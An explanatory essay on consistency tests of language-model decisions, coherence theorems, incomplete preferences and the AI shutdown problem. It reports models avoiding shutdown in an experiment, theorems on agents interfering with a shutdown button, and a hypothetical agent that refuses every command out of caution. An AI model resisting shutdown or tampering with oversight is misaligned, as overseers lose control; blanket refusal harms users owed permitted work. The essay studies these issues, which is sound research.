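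Someone who dislikes risk can reasonably decline a gamble with a higher average payoff. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) fitted a utility function to each model's decisions to accept or decline contracts, and found risk aversion in every model. But risk aversion can't explain why GPT-4o mini took the gamble on 53.6% of trials in which its average payoff was lower. Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble on 31.9% of trials in which its average payoff was higher and 22.8% of those in which it was lower, and none of the utility models that Marks and Vollberg tried fitted its choices well.

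### Choosing the plainly worse option

We need to know less about the utility function to rule out a choice that another option dominates. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) set up such choices with two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B that the two had equal value and a 1:1 exchange rate, but that people favoured one of them. In one version, they said that people preferred 11 Tenits to 12 Tanas.

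The models then chose between a sure amount of one currency and a lottery that paid either 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas, with even odds. The lottery always pays 10 units, so a sure 8 or 5 units of either currency is worse. When the sure amount was 10 units, so that both options paid the same, 37.5% of runs took it when it was in the favoured currency but not when it was in the other. When the sure amount was 5 units, 17.0% of runs still did this, even though taking it halved their winnings.

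These runs might pass a consistency test. A risk-averse agent with no use for Tanas could sensibly prefer 5 Tenits to an even chance of 10. To call the choice a mistake, the evaluator has to assume that the agent wants money it can exchange, which is a modest restriction on the class of utility functions.

In a second experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih told the models only that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone who valued the currencies equally would make that choice, so it isn't evidence that people favour Tenits. The information swayed the models about as much as before. GPT-4o's explanations show that in every run it treated the choices as evidence of a preference.

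The models did much better on a simpler financial task. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) gave twelve models pairs of investments described by expected return and standard deviation, and had them answer without reasoning first. When one investment had both a higher return and a lower standard deviation, all twelve models gave that investment the higher probability every time.

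Both studies tested GPT-4o. It identified the better investment when the prompt contained only the relevant numbers, but a remark about other people's tastes could lead it to choose half as much money. An evaluator should therefore test for dominated choices in prompts with the kind of distracting text the model will see in use.

Buchanan and Foster's perfect scores also depend on averaging. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because most of the models favoured the option in a certain position. When the two investments were identical, several models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, almost always picked the same label. This doesn't matter when the options are identical, but it could affect choices between nearly equal options.

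### Adding an option that should not matter

Someone who prefers driving to cycling should not switch to cycling just because walking becomes possible. Buchanan and Foster tested a stricter condition, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay exactly the same when a third becomes available. To test this, they added a third investment that was worse than both original ones.

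Every model's odds of choosing one investment over another changed with what else was on the menu. On a scale where 1 means no change, the models scored between 0.122 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.920 for Llama 3.1 8B. For a single comparison, a score of 0.122 means that the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and a score of 0.920 means a factor of about 1.2. The models' rankings of the investments were still usually transitive, with scores from 0.857 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to a perfect 1.000 for several others.

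*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) reports a pre-registered study, with 299,463 calls, of Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. The task was to sort messages and news stories by topic. On the two main datasets, adding one label typically changed the odds between the correct label and its strongest rival by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. For Qwen3.5 4B, a small language model, the factor was between 2 and 3.

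Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each label removed the effect in Jev. But choosing the label with the highest "yes" probability gave the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often, so making a model more consistent can make it less accurate.

A change in the odds is also compatible with maximising utility. Suppose a commuter who owns one red bicycle is equally likely to want to drive or cycle each morning. The odds of driving against taking the red bicycle are 1 to 1. If the commuter buys an equally good blue bicycle and picks between the bicycles at random, these odds become 2 to 1, although the commuter still does what they most want every morning. Jev behaved somewhat like this when the researchers added a paraphrase of the wrong label. The correct label kept almost all of its probability, and most of the paraphrase's probability came from the original wrong label.

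This explanation doesn't cover Buchanan and Foster's results, because a worse investment is not a duplicate of either original one. But even in their results, a change in the odds conflicts with a utility function only if it changes which option the model favours, which is most likely when the model favours the original options almost equally.

### Which answers belong to the same agent?

All these tests assume that the answers come from one decision maker. For a language model, the evaluator partly chooses whether this is true. Andrews recommends giving the model a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster, within each batch of questions and testing consistency only within that role. But Andrews would count it as a violation if rewording a problem changed the model's answer.

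This is a sensible compromise, because either extreme makes the test useless. If every prompt counts as a different agent, each agent makes only one choice, so no agent can be inconsistent. If all prompts count as one agent, the model fails the test when it follows instructions to be cautious in one conversation and bold in another.

The results can depend heavily on this decision. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models, none of them using reasoning, which of two moral violations was worse. Each model answered 12 sets of questions, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation. Each set covered all 21 pairs of seven principles, such as loyalty, fairness and avoiding physical harm.

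Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking of the seven principles, meaning that the model favoured the higher-ranked principle at least half of the time in every pair. Random answers would fit some ranking in only about 0.2% of sets. But only 8 sets still fitted when the threshold was 90% instead of half, and only 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. Swapping the order of the two violations changed the ranking, or the pattern of contradictions, in 26 of 30 cases.

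When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a clear ranking. For three of those four, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, it matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A small example shows how this can happen:

| How often the model chooses | First order | Second order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
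| B over C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A over C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

The model's majority choices form a cycle in both presentation orders. In the first order, it usually chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, and in the second it usually chooses the reverse. Yet averaging over the two orders ranks A above B above C. These averages describe the model's behaviour in use only if the operator shuffles the options at random. If users always see the same order, the evaluator should test that order.

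Surrounding text can also change a model's apparent utility function. Yechiam and Tarabeih gave GPT-4o the abstract of a paper on *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains, and told it to use only that information. GPT-4o weighted losses 1.79 times as heavily as gains after reading an abstract that reported strong loss aversion, and 1.04 times after one that reported almost none. The instruction may explain much of this difference. But Marks and Vollberg found a similar dependence without such an instruction when they asked models how good or bad various gains and losses would feel. The ratings rose steeply for small amounts and then levelled off when each amount had its own prompt, but were almost proportional to the money when all the amounts were in one prompt. The ratings did not reliably predict the models' choices any better than the amounts of money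 did.

An operator can sometimes avoid deciding how many agents there are. In the example with two budgets, suppose the model made the first purchase as a safety officer and the second as an engineer. It made only one choice in each role, so it didn't contradict itself in either. But if the operator pays for both purchases and cares only about the total hours, buying the bundles in the opposite weeks still saves $110, so the combined policy is dominated for that operator, whichever roles the model was playing.

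### Consistent choices with terrible goals

Andrews warns that a model can satisfy every axiom and still have a terrible prior or utility function. A model that spends its whole budget on computing every week and none on human review satisfies GARP. A forecaster that gives every command a zero chance of being harmful can't lose to a Dutch book as long as its other probabilities are consistent with that.

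Developers can also give a model different goals without making it any less consistent. Buchanan and Foster trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose investments according to a chosen utility function. They trained one version with almost no risk aversion and another with much more, and each version's choices closely matched its target. A consistency test can't show which version is better for a particular user, even though a pensioner and a hedge fund would want different levels of risk aversion.

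This matters even more if developers use the tests in training. Andrews proposes penalising a model for the size of its Dutch books or for falling short of a perfect index. A model could reduce the second penalty by learning sensible trade-offs between review and computing, or by learning to buy only computing. Andrews therefore recommends using the penalties alongside training signals that reward good behaviour directly.

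## Does avoiding dominated policies force an agent to have a utility function?

Language models often fail consistency tests, but some AI safety researchers expect more advanced systems to pass them. They argue that an advanced system will avoid dominated policies, and that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will sometimes follow one. They often add that expected utility maximisers are likely to gather resources and resist shutdown. Since any behaviour maximises some utility function of whole histories, the argument is informative only if utility depends on something narrower, such as results.

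In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the theorems people cite for the first premise establishes it. These include the complete class theorem, which abramdemski considers the best foundation for expected utility.

### Pointing to an improvement

The usual alternatives to the complete class theorem are Dutch books and money pumps. In a *money pump*, a trader exploits someone whose preferences go in a circle. *Partial Prescriptions For Decisions With Partial Knowledge* (Manski, 2008) repeats a version in which Pandora prefers an orange to an apple, a fig to an orange, and an apple to a fig. She pays a penny for each exchange, so after three exchanges she has her original apple and three fewer pennies.

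abramdemski objects that such arguments constrain real decisions because of what would happen in imaginary ones. An agent may never meet the trader, and being willing to bet on something is not the same as believing it. He accepts that circular preferences can have a real cost, as when someone keeps switching between three flavours of ice cream and never gets any. But the complete class theorem doesn't need an exploiter. It concerns the problem that the agent actually faces, and a policy that the agent could adopt to do better.

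Manski similarly objects to the theorems of Savage and of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which require consistency across choices that a person may never face. A farmer deciding what to plant wants profit from the fields that exist. If the farmer has no probabilities, Manski thinks the only rule that everyone should accept is to avoid dominated actions. Maximising expected profit obeys this rule, but minimax regret can too, so expected profit has no special status. abramdemski agrees with much of Manski's later paper, *Actualist Rationality*, but rejects its dismissal of complete class theorems, which he thinks address Manski's concerns "almost precisely."

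One of Manski's own examples helps abramdemski's case. A farmer has three fields and does not know which crop the year will favour. The profits per field are:

| Choice | Year that favours corn | Year that favours soy |
|---|---|---|
| Corn | 2 | −1 |
| Soy | −1 | 2 |
| Leave fallow | 0 | 0 |

The first field can have corn or soy, the second can have soy or lie fallow, and the third can have corn or lie fallow. Suppose the farmer plants corn in the first field and soy in the second, and leaves the third fallow. These choices form a cycle, favouring corn over soy, soy over fallow, and fallow over corn. Yet the plan earns a total profit of 1 in either year, and none of the other seven plans dominates it.

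A mixture does dominate the circular plan. If the farmer plants soy in the second field and corn in the third, and tosses a coin to choose between corn and soy in the first, the expected profit is 1.5 in either year. As the theorem requires, no prior supports the circular plan, because leaving the third field fallow makes sense only if the chance of a corn year is at most 1/3, while choosing corn over soy in the first makes sense only if it is at least 1/2.

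Manski could reply that the coin toss yields a total of 0 or 3, while the circular plan guarantees 1. A farmer who would go bankrupt with less than 1 should keep the circular plan. That plan is also not dominated under the stricter version of dominance that Manski and Tetenov propose, which compares the whole distribution of losses. They suspect that statisticians settled on average loss partly because of the axioms of von Neumann, Morgenstern and Savage. If so, using a theorem about average losses to justify expected utility partly assumes the conclusion. The farmer can avoid this dispute by planting half of the first field with each crop, which guarantees 1.5, but not every choice can be divided this way.

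### What the theorem takes for granted

Thornley objects that the complete class theorem applies only to agents whose preferences within each state are complete and transitive. Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Wald's losses guarantee this because they are numbers, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. abramdemski's most general version replaces the numbers with a ranking of the options in each state, so it assumes completeness too.

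Thornley argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences even if it always chooses something when it has to, because lacking a preference between two options can mean either indifference or a *preferential gap*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will prefer either pot once we add a dollar to it. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. In that case, they have a preferential gap between the two, so their preferences are incomplete.

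Rohin Shah replied that all theorems have assumptions and that a summary in English need not list every one. He offered a small theorem of his own about an agent that puts a price on every switch from one possible world to another. If no series of switches can return this agent to its starting world with less money, its preferences are not cyclic. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it only rules out cyclic preferences, and Shah acknowledged that pricing every switch assumes completeness.

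People on both sides of the debate came to agree that an agent with complete and transitive preferences has to maximise expected utility to avoid dominated policies, and that this result does not show that an agent's preferences will be complete. They still disagreed about whether earlier writers had made a mistake or only left out an assumption.

Thornley is right about the standard theorem, but a similar result holds for some agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose an agent cares about two goods and has no rate at which it would trade one for the other. Treat the amount of each good in each state as a separate coordinate. A policy is then dominated if another policy gives at least as much on average in every coordinate and more in at least one. If there are finitely many coordinates and the agent can randomise between policies, the separating hyperplane argument gives each coordinate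 a weight, so an undominated policy maximises a weighted sum of the average amounts.

This only shows that some weights fit the agent's policy in one problem. Different weights may fit its policy in the next. To argue that the agent has to use the same weights every time, we have to judge its policies in several problems together.

### Two choices, judged separately and together

Suppose an AI agent cares about recovering lost files and saving hours of staff time, and has no exchange rate between them. It first chooses between recovering three files and saving one hour. It then chooses between saving three hours and recovering one file. The possible totals are:

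| First choice | Second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 3 files | 3 hours | 3 files and 3 hours |
| 3 files | 1 file | 4 files |
| 1 hour | 3 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 hour | 1 file | 1 file and 1 hour |

In each choice, one option recovers more files and the other saves more hours, so neither dominates. An agent that saves one hour and then recovers one file therefore never chooses a dominated option. But it ends up with one file and one hour, when taking the other option both times would have given it three of each.

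No exchange rate between hours and files can justify preferring one hour to three files and also preferring one file to three hours. The first preference requires an hour to be worth at least three files, and the second requires it to be worth at most a third of a file.

With more choices, the agent has less freedom. Suppose it faces 100 choices between recovering one file and saving between 0.1 and 10 hours, with the hours rising by 0.1 from one choice to the next. If it turns down 5 hours in favour of a file but elsewhere takes 2 hours instead of a file, reversing both choices saves 3 more hours and recovers the same number of files. To avoid all such losses, it must take the hours whenever they exceed a fixed cut-off and the file otherwise. Only 101 of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible plans do this, although all of them avoid domination when each choice is judged separately. An agent that takes the file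 instead of 2 hours but takes 2.1 hours instead of the file behaves as if a file is worth between 2 and 2.1 hours.

So the more choices we judge as one problem, the closer an undominated agent has to come to having a fixed exchange rate.

Whether choices should be judged together depends partly on what we know. Manski also considers a farmer who will be allowed to plant only one of the three fields and must commit in advance to a choice for each, which he compares to programming an industrial robot or a trading system. If the farmer has no probabilities for which field it will be, all eight plans are undominated. If each field is equally likely to be the one, whichever kind of year it is, the expected profits are one third of the earlier totals. Planting corn in the first field and leaving the others fallow then yields an average of 2/3 or −1/3, depending on the year, and is dominated by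 planting corn, soy and corn, which yields 1 or 0. An evaluator who wants to judge an AI agent's responses to many possible requests as one policy likewise has to know how often each request will arise.

### Remembering what it turned down

An agent can also avoid dominated totals by remembering its earlier choices. Thornley proposes the rule that an agent should never choose something worse than an option it has already turned down.

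In the example with files and hours, suppose an agent knows both choices in advance and starts by saving one hour. It has then turned down the chance of three files and three hours. Recovering one file in the second choice would leave it with one file and one hour, which is worse, so the rule forbids that. The agent saves three hours instead, for a total of four hours. It still has no preference between four hours and the three files and three hours it could have had, and adding a few minutes to the four hours would not create one.

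The rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as the agent looks ahead and its strict preferences are transitive. Suppose the agent turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule could make it act against its preferences only by forbidding B when it prefers B to C. But the rule forbids B only if B is worse than A, and then, by transitivity, C is worse than A too. An agent that looked ahead would have seen this and taken A.

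Manski makes a similar point about Pandora, whose behaviour he calls "awfully stupid." She treats each trade as if it were the only one. If she recognised that she faced a series of trades, she could treat them as a single choice.

Thornley's rule answers the claim that an agent with incomplete preferences is bound to lose out. But an agent with a fixed exchange rate can end up with an undominated total without remembering its previous choice or foreseeing the next one. An AI service that handles each request in a separate call, with no shared memory, can't follow Thornley's rule across calls. If an agent learns of the second choice only after making the first, it never knowingly turned down three files and three hours, so Thornley would blame a bad total on the agent's ignorance rather than its preferences.

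The agent could extend the rule to avoid, at each new choice, any total worse than one it could have had by choosing differently earlier. Suppose that, in the series of 100 choices, it has taken the file instead of 2 hours and taken 2.1 hours instead of the file. The extended rule then determines all its remaining choices, which match those of an agent that values a file at 2.05 hours. The agent's preferences may still be incomplete, but the incompleteness no longer affects these choices.

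How long the agent's memory lasts also matters. Suppose it faces the original two choices every morning, follows Thornley's rule during the day, forgets everything overnight, and tosses a coin whenever it has no preference. On half of the days, it starts by saving one hour and ends with four hours. On the other half, it starts by recovering three files. The rule then allows either option, so the agent is equally likely to end with three files and three hours or with four files. It averages 1.75 files and 2.75 hours a day. No day's result is dominated, but the agent would do better on average by recovering three files and saving three hours every day.

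### Why a shutdown button needs more than a tie

Thornley's interest in incomplete preferences comes from the *shutdown problem*, the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. In 2024 he published theorems suggesting that such an agent is hard to design if it has ordinary preferences.

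*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out the first theorem. An agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make someone less likely to press it, or press it. The agent will reliably act to prevent a press if it prefers what will happen when nobody presses the button, and will press the button itself if it prefers what will happen after a press. Suppose staying on is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 10% if the agent does nothing, 1% if it interferes and 90% if it presses. The expected values of these options are 9.4, 9.94 and 4.6, so the agent interferes.

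The theorem assumes that the agent looks ahead, favours higher chances of better outcomes, and does not mind tampering with the button in itself. Making the agent indifferent between staying on and shutting down would be one way to avoid the problem. According to Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon's *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Thornley's other main result is that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have a preference about the button.

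If an agent has complete preferences, a slight improvement to one of two options is enough to end its indifference between them. Suppose an agent is indifferent between shutting down now and finishing a task with ten files recovered. If it values files at all, it prefers recovering eleven files to recovering ten, and therefore to shutting down, so the prospect of one more file is enough to make it interfere with the shutdown. A developer could prevent this by making the agent indifferent between ten and eleven files, but then it would be bad at recovering files. An agent with a preferential gap between shutting down and finishing the task can prefer eleven files to ten without preferring either to shutting down.

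Thorstad objects that the first theorem leaves out what happens when someone asks the agent to shut down. For example, his dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but prefers to drop it when told to. A request can also change the beliefs of an agent with complete preferences, giving it a reason to stop. Suppose carrying on is worth 10 if all is well and −100 if something has gone wrong, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent puts the chance of a problem at 1%, carrying on has an expected value of 8.9. If a request to stop raises that chance to 30%, the expected value falls to −23, so the agent shuts down.

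This works only if the agent cares about the harm and takes the request as good evidence of it. Thorstad thinks people who worry about shutdown should have to defend the assumption that an agent would care too little to stop, even when its actions would cause a catastrophe. He is right that Thornley's theorem does not establish this assumption, but it also does not establish that the agent will care enough, which a developer who wants a guarantee has to show.

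### Training away preferences about length

Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between *trajectories*, or possible histories, of the same length. Such an agent would prefer collecting five coins to collecting four if it shut down at the same time in both cases, but would have no preference between shutting down earlier and later, even if running longer would let it collect more coins.

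Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this idea in 2026 by training agents to collect coins on small grids, where an agent could press a button to delay its shutdown. Thorstad gives the two measures they used. Neutrality is

−Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l),

where Pr(l) is the probability that the agent runs for length l. It is highest when every available length is equally likely. Usefulness is

Σ Pr(l) × (average coins collected at length l) / (most coins obtainable on average at length l).

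Training rewarded agents for varying the length of their runs and for collecting as many coins as possible at each length. The agents scored close to the maximum on both. The result is promising, but grids with a few coins are much simpler than the tasks people give to language models.

Thorstad argues that neutrality about when to shut down greatly reduces an agent's performance. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or delay its shutdown and collect two coins in five steps. A neutral agent does each half of the time and averages 1.5 coins, while an agent that always delayed its shutdown would collect two. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would average 50.5 and the other would collect 100. The neutral agent still scores 1, the maximum, on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness, because it does as well as possible at each length. They acknowledge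 that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of "usefulness".

An evaluator who counts only coins would therefore say that always delaying dominates the neutral policy. But no policy dominates another if the evaluator adds a state in which the agent has a fault and the damage from a longer run makes delaying worth −10 coins. Always delaying then yields 2 without the fault and −10 with it, never delaying yields 1 in both states, and the neutral policy yields 1.5 and −4.5. However, the neutral policy is optimal only if the chance of a fault is exactly 1/12, and it still delays shutdown half of the time when there is a fault.

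Neutrality is more helpful when resisting shutdown has a cost. Suppose an agent will collect three coins if someone shuts it down early and six otherwise, with even odds, for an average of 4.5. By spending one coin, it can reduce the chance of an early shutdown to 1%, for an average of 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.97. An agent that maximizes its average number of coins would spend the coin, but one that compares its options separately for each run length would not, because it would have two coins instead of three after a short run and five instead of six after a long one.

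Thorstad compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you would be better off having kept the money. The argument fails because not paying makes jail more likely. Wald's test avoids this mistake because a state is a fact that the agent's policy doesn't change. If the agent can influence the length of a run, that length is not a state. Thornley's proposal deliberately builds the mistake into the agent, so that it disregards its own influence on when it is shut down.

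### When people can't compare the options

Benavoli and colleagues' case for incomplete preferences concerns people rather than machines. They study an *assistance game*, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what it is. The robot can act, do nothing, or let the person decide.

Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting without asking is worth 2 on average. A person who always decides correctly would approve only good actions, so letting them decide is worth 6. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, it is worth

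0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e = 6 − 10e,

and the robot does better by acting alone if e is above 40%.

Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and the people usually have to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues show that someone who can't compare two answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow, which looks like a mistake to a robot that assumes complete preferences. The robot could then overestimate how often the person makes mistakes and stop letting them decide. Benavoli and colleagues argue that the robot's model of human preferences should allow for options that a person can't compare.

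This argument supports a way of modelling people, while Thornley's supports a way of training agents, so a developer could accept either without the other.

### Putting the shutdown instruction first

Benavoli and colleagues propose a different kind of preference for agents facing the shutdown problem. They first suppose that an agent adds the value of its task to the value of obeying the shutdown instruction. If obeying is worth 100 points, the agent will disobey whenever doing so gains it more than 100 points from its task. If obeying is worth a million points, the agent will still disobey when it can gain more than a million.

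They therefore recommend *lexicographic* preferences, which rank options the way a dictionary orders words. The agent first compares options by whether they obey the instruction, and considers the task only to break ties. No amount of success at the task can make up for disobeying. These preferences can be complete, but they violate the *Archimedean property*, which requires that enough of a smaller good can always outweigh a larger one.

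Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested a verbal version of this priority in an experiment that Thorstad describes. They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the models were told to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when it was told that allowing the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. The priority nearly worked, but a lexicographic agent that understood the instruction would never have avoided the shutdown. These models are more than a year old.

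An agent with lexicographic priorities replaces the complete class theorem's single weighted sum with an ordered list of sums. It maximises the first, then uses the second to choose among the policies that tie, and so on. In a finite problem, a single sum is still enough. If the file-deletion agent gives priority to minimising its risk on harmful commands, it follows (stop, stop), the only policy with zero risk on them. An agent with a single weighted sum would do the same if it gave harmful commands more than 13.5 times the weight of safe ones, so an evaluator can't tell the two agents apart. Scaling up all the losses on safe commands raises this threshold proportionally, to 1,350 for a factor of 100, so no finite weight is large enough for every finite problem.

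With infinitely many policies, there may be no such weight even for a single problem. There was none for the forecaster who always predicts 0 for heads, but a list of sums that puts tails first and heads second supports that forecast. Unlike a prior that gives heads zero probability, the list uses heads to break ties between policies that do equally well on tails. Likewise, a list with rain first and sun second gives the commuter who is certain of rain a reason to avoid the route that is worse in sun. The second sum has the same effect as an infinitesimal weight.

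In the comments on abramdemski's post, cousin_it pointed out another use for a second sum. Suppose the boundary of the achievable set is flat and then curves smoothly away. Only one weighted sum is maximised at the point where the flat part meets the curve, and it is equally high along the whole flat part. To choose that point, the agent has to break the tie, for instance by maximising U + V first and then U.

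Lexicographic priorities cause trouble when an agent can never be certain of achieving its first goal. The file-deletion agent that puts avoiding harmful commands first refuses every command, because even a tiny chance of harm outweighs any amount of useful work. The priority that Benavoli and colleagues propose avoids much of this problem because it concerns a clear instruction, which an agent can usually obey with near certainty. But if there is always some small chance that its shutdown will fail, an agent with this priority could spend all its time testing its off switch.

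The priority also has to cover interference with the button. If the agent's first goal is only to obey the instruction when it receives one, it can meet that goal by making sure that nobody can give the instruction. Allowing the instruction and preventing it then satisfy the first goal equally well, so the agent chooses between them by how well they serve its task. Thornley's first theorem applies again, so the agent will try to prevent the instruction if it can achieve more by staying on. A developer could give "do not interfere with the button" first priority as well, but Thornley doubts that we can reliably train an agent to be averse to every kind of interference.
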